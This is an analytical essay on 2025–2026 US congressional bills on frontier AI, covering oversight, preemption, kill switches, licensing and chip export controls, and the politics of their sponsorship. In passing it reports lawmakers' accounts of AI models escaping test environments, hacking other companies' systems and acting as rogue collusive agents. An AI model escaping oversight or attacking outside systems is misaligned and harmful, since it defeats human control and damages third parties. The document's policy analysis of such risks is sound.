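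That December, the four and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the idea into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. With that title, the sponsors answered the handicap argument in advance. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired. Still, two Republican senators had backed a government check on models before release, which few in their party would do in 2026.

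Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect employees of AI companies from retaliation if they reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this the gold standard for such laws, because a company could create a serious danger legally.

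Grassley's bill has almost everything that should help a safety measure pass. It wouldn't delay any model, so the handicap argument hardly applies. Its supporters also don't need to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, because an employee could report a bioweapon risk, a model that escapes, or a theft by Chinese spies. More than a year later, the ARI letter to Senate leaders still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

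Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in September 2025. Their bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley has cited several dangers in promoting the bill, so it is hard to attribute the partnership to any one of them.

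### The Obernolte–Trahan bargain

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, wanted Congress to override state AI laws, while Lori Trahan wanted more federal oversight of AI. Each needed votes from the other's party. Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

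Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published their draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Obernolte accepted mandatory safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, along with $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock called the draft a true compromise and said "everyone hates it".

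Trahan gained more than a national copy of the state laws. In Illinois, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to demand as little as possible. Under the draft, CAISI could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and revoke the licenses of bad ones. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. To show why this matters, Bullock cites xAI, whose published plan complies with California's law but describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms.

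Even so, while CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor, the draft left unclear whether the company had to fix the problems the auditor found.

How much Trahan gave up depended on how judges would read the words "specifically regulating." If they covered only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Congress would be replacing state audits and reports with federal ones. Bullock thinks most AI safety groups would have supported that exchange or stayed neutral. But he expects courts to judge a state law by its effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already did. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be void if companies could obey it only by retraining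 their models. A Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be void.

Readers of the draft disagreed about whether it would override Illinois's frontier law, one of the laws most obviously at stake. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, but Bullock was sure that it would.

Critics mostly attacked the terms of the exchange and accepted that the danger was real. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A commission of House Democrats said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

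Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the oversight part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. They left out sections on schools and labor data, and narrowed the national standard to transparency, audits and reports about catastrophic risk. That was close to the exchange Bullock had recommended. Several AI safety organizations then endorsed the bill, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

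Narrower preemption can explain why safety groups came to support the bill, but better wording can't, since the sponsors described the danger in much the same way in June and July. The Hugging Face breach, which became public a week before the bill came out, may also have made some groups more willing to accept its terms.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the six sponsors' differing reasons for supporting the bill. They evidently did not need to agree on what "catastrophe" means to support the same text. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill spared small companies from red tape. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican,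 cited the escape of OpenAI's models but also said that guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Trahan and Obernolte both spoke of catastrophic risk and American competitiveness.

### Switches and duties

Members of Congress announced three of the table's measures on July 23. They included the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu said was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

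An off switch is attractive to Republicans who worry about China because it imposes little burden until someone uses it and does not delay a release. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, later argued in an op-ed that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

The third was a bill on "distillation attacks", in which a foreign company trains its own model on an American model's answers. The bill would let AI companies share information about these attacks and other security threats, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and one of the Senate's leading advocates of chip controls. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, joined them from the House.

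In September, Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a Senate bill. Stan reported that the draft included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Courts usually enforce a duty of care after the fact, by deciding whether a company was careless. The draft also included a power to block unsafe models and would preempt state laws.

This was a larger version of the Obernolte–Trahan bargain, with more federal power on one side and potentially more state laws on the other. Unlike any House bill, it had the Senate majority leader's support. On September 10, Gold reported that senators might introduce it within a week. But in December Hashim and colleagues called the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill among the serious proposals, so the Senate talks had evidently not produced a bipartisan bill by then.

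### Three stronger bills in December

By early December, there were three competing frontier AI bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues called the last feature "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In September, he had warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that developers were starting to "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and wrote that he had been hearing for years about an existential threat to humankind. He promised "commonsense regulations" in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, but the bill is a full licensing system, with testing by independent organizations.

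The SAFE AI Act goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

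The sponsors made their bill sound rather modest in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies should "show they've done their homework" and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. She did not mention escapes or catastrophes. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, hoped for an age of "responsible AI innovation".

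Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three measures, and it is the only one that lost its Republican sponsor. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the new version. The obvious explanation is that the revision removed preemption, which he had pursued for more than a year, though he may also have objected to something else or wanted more time.

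Trahan also had less reason to make concessions by then. Democrats had won the midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. A Democrat who gave up state laws in December would have done so to win Republican votes that the party might need less a month later. But Trump could still veto a bill, and passing one would still usually take 60 votes in the Senate.

### The measure closest to passing

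Banks and other Republican senators wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, and Congress was far more willing to act on this than on frontier models. In July, lawmakers moved to put three measures into the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this as an escalation of the US-China technology rivalry. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar Nvidia and its competitors for at least 18 months from selling chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China. The other two are the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment.

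Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to let the measures into the bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, Banks's office released remarks in which he still urged the Senate to pass them (*Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, IANS, 2026).

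Banks exaggerated slightly when he told his audience that more than 60 percent of Americans did not want to send the best chips to China. In the survey he cited, 57 percent supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 percent opposed them. The 64 percent figure came from a different question, about whether chip policy should prioritize stopping China from gaining a military advantage or letting American firms sell abroad.

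Presenting catastrophe as national defeat is not always enough to get a law passed. A similar measure failed a year earlier, though it addressed the same danger, was also attached to the annual defense bill and shared a main sponsor. In 2025, Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in that year's defense bill, but congressional leaders took it out in December after Nvidia lobbied against it.

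Nvidia's reputation had worsened by the second attempt. On the day Scott gave his approval, his committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. Members of both parties attacked him, and Banks said the hearing was the most bipartisan he had ever taken part in. The scandal probably helped the measures in 2026 by making Nvidia, their main opponent, less persuasive.

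### From sponsorship to law

Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That week, ten House members wrote to their leaders about "dozens of bipartisan bills" that committees had already approved. Their higher count may include bills approved since that Congress began in January 2025 and bills that only partly concerned AI.

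Seven Democrats and three Republicans signed the letter, which asked for action "before true catastrophes occur". They included Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu, Beyer and Jacobs, who between them had sponsored or would soon sponsor five of the frontier measures in the table. These members agreed in the letter on how to describe the danger, but by December they were backing different bills.

The AI Overwatch Act got furthest as a standalone bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Later votes will be harder to interpret because the measure is now part of a defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and a member may vote for one because of soldiers' pay rather than chips. The House had passed its version of the current bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and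 Senate*).

None of the frontier safety bills had become law by early December. Any that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left, so he was probably thinking of the next Congress.

### How opponents used the China argument

Opponents made the handicap argument most clearly against the chip controls, which were meant to handicap China. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress to leave the controls out of the defense bill, to protect American technology "without harming the AI chip industry". *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD also lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the measures.

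Opponents of the Great American AI Act made other objections. NetChoice, the technology trade group, said the act's audits and data-sharing rules could endanger "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". This objection concerns cost and confidentiality and does not depend on competition with China.

The sponsors talked about China or American leadership more than these opponents did. Trahan said that the FRONTIER Act would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The Alliance for a Better Future, which endorsed the bill, praised it for "preserving America's leadership in AI", according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors may therefore have preferred audits and reports to waiting periods because they anticipated the handicap argument before anybody made it in public.

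Silence from opponents is also hard to interpret. Speaker Mike Johnson decides which bills reach the House floor, so he can stop the FRONTIER Act without giving a reason. Opponents usually start arguing publicly when a bill looks likely to pass. They may have raised the China argument against the chip controls partly because the controls had a real chance of passing.

If the SAFE AI Act gets that far, its limits on pace will make it an obvious target for opponents. The Kill Switch Act is much less vulnerable to attack.

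### Meaning or tool?

The fairest comparisons are between measures that share a meaning of "catastrophic" but use different policy tools, or that share a tool but differ in meaning. The best examples of the first kind concern loss of control. Schiff, Jacobs and Lieu all worried about AI systems acting on their own. Lieu proposed an emergency shutdown and found a Republican sponsor, while Schiff proposed approval before release and did not. This suggests that the tool matters. But Jacobs and Beyer found a Republican sponsor for the SAFE AI Act, which is stricter than Schiff's bill, so strictness alone can't explain the lack of Republican support.

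Schiff's record doesn't settle whether Republican support depends on the danger a bill addresses or the tool it uses, because his two bills differ in both. His distillation bill, which had two Republican partners, is meant to stop foreign companies from copying American models. It helps companies share information, which they mostly want to do anyway. The MONITOR Act, which had no Republican partners, would license models that might escape control, and could stop companies from releasing a product.

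Senators have proposed requiring approval before release to prevent different dangers. In 2024, Republicans Romney and Jerry Moran sponsored it to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. When Schiff sponsored it in 2026 to prevent a loss of control, no Republican joined him. Perhaps Republicans find weapons a better reason for licensing than a loss of control. But their party also changed between the two proposals, as Vance, Cruz and Johnson made opposition to AI regulation a Republican cause. Romney also often disagreed with his party and was about to retire.

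Some Republicans seem willing to accept quite strong federal powers if they get preemption in return. The three versions of the Obernolte–Trahan bill come closest to a controlled comparison, because much of the text and one lead sponsor stayed the same. The June draft had broad preemption and a Republican co-leader. The July bill had narrower preemption and three Republicans. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, and no Republican has formally joined it. In the Senate, Cruz and Thune were prepared to discuss a power to block models in a September draft that also overrode state laws.

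Maloy, the exception, supported the SAFE AI Act partly because it let Utah keep its own rules, a reason many of the Republicans who fought the 2025 moratorium would have shared. Preemption can therefore attract Republicans who want one national standard for business and put off those who care about states' powers. Hawley, a Republican, does not fully fit the pattern either, since he sponsored both compulsory testing and whistleblower protection and distrusts the technology companies that preemption would help.

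The politics of a policy tool can also change quickly. In June, NetChoice attacked compulsory audits. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would formalize the administration's existing approach to releases, which already works much like licensing. Republicans in Congress have tolerated that approach under Trump, but have not sponsored a bill that would let a later president use it too.

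### Coding to fit a theory

The table lists loss of control as the main meaning of "catastrophic" for only three of the 13 measures, and one of those, the MONITOR Act, has no Republican sponsor. Among the other ten, the revised FRONTIER Act has no Republican sponsor either. This is a weak pattern at best, because with so few measures a researcher can find almost any pattern by choosing labels to fit.

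The researcher could easily defend moving the revised FRONTIER Act into the loss-of-control group, because Trahan's September letter cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents. The group would then have four of the 13 measures, including both that lack a Republican sponsor. If those two were placed among the 13 at random, the chance of both landing in that group would be only 1 in 13, and the researcher might conclude that fear of rogue AI repels Republicans. If Hawley's bill were added too, because he promoted it with the phrase "rogue AI agent swarms", the chance would rise to about 1 in 8.

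The evidence linking a measure's tools to its sponsors' parties is also weak. Eight of the measures would let the government license, block, suspend or shut down a model, and both measures without a Republican sponsor are among them. That would happen by chance about 36 percent of the time. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the three versions of the Obernolte–Trahan bill as separate cases.

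The choice of measures also creates a bias. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Reporters tend to write about bills with sponsors from both parties because those might pass, so a list of well-known bills will make cooperation look more common than it is. Obscure bills with sponsors from only one party could show which dangers and tools fail to attract the other.

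A more reliable study would include every AI bill from the last two Congresses. One group of coders would read only the sponsors' statements and record the danger they describe, and another would read only the bill's text and record the policy tool it uses. Neither group would see the sponsors' names or parties. The researchers would record preemption separately and count how many members of each party signed on, because one Republican sponsor is much weaker evidence of bipartisan support than thirty.
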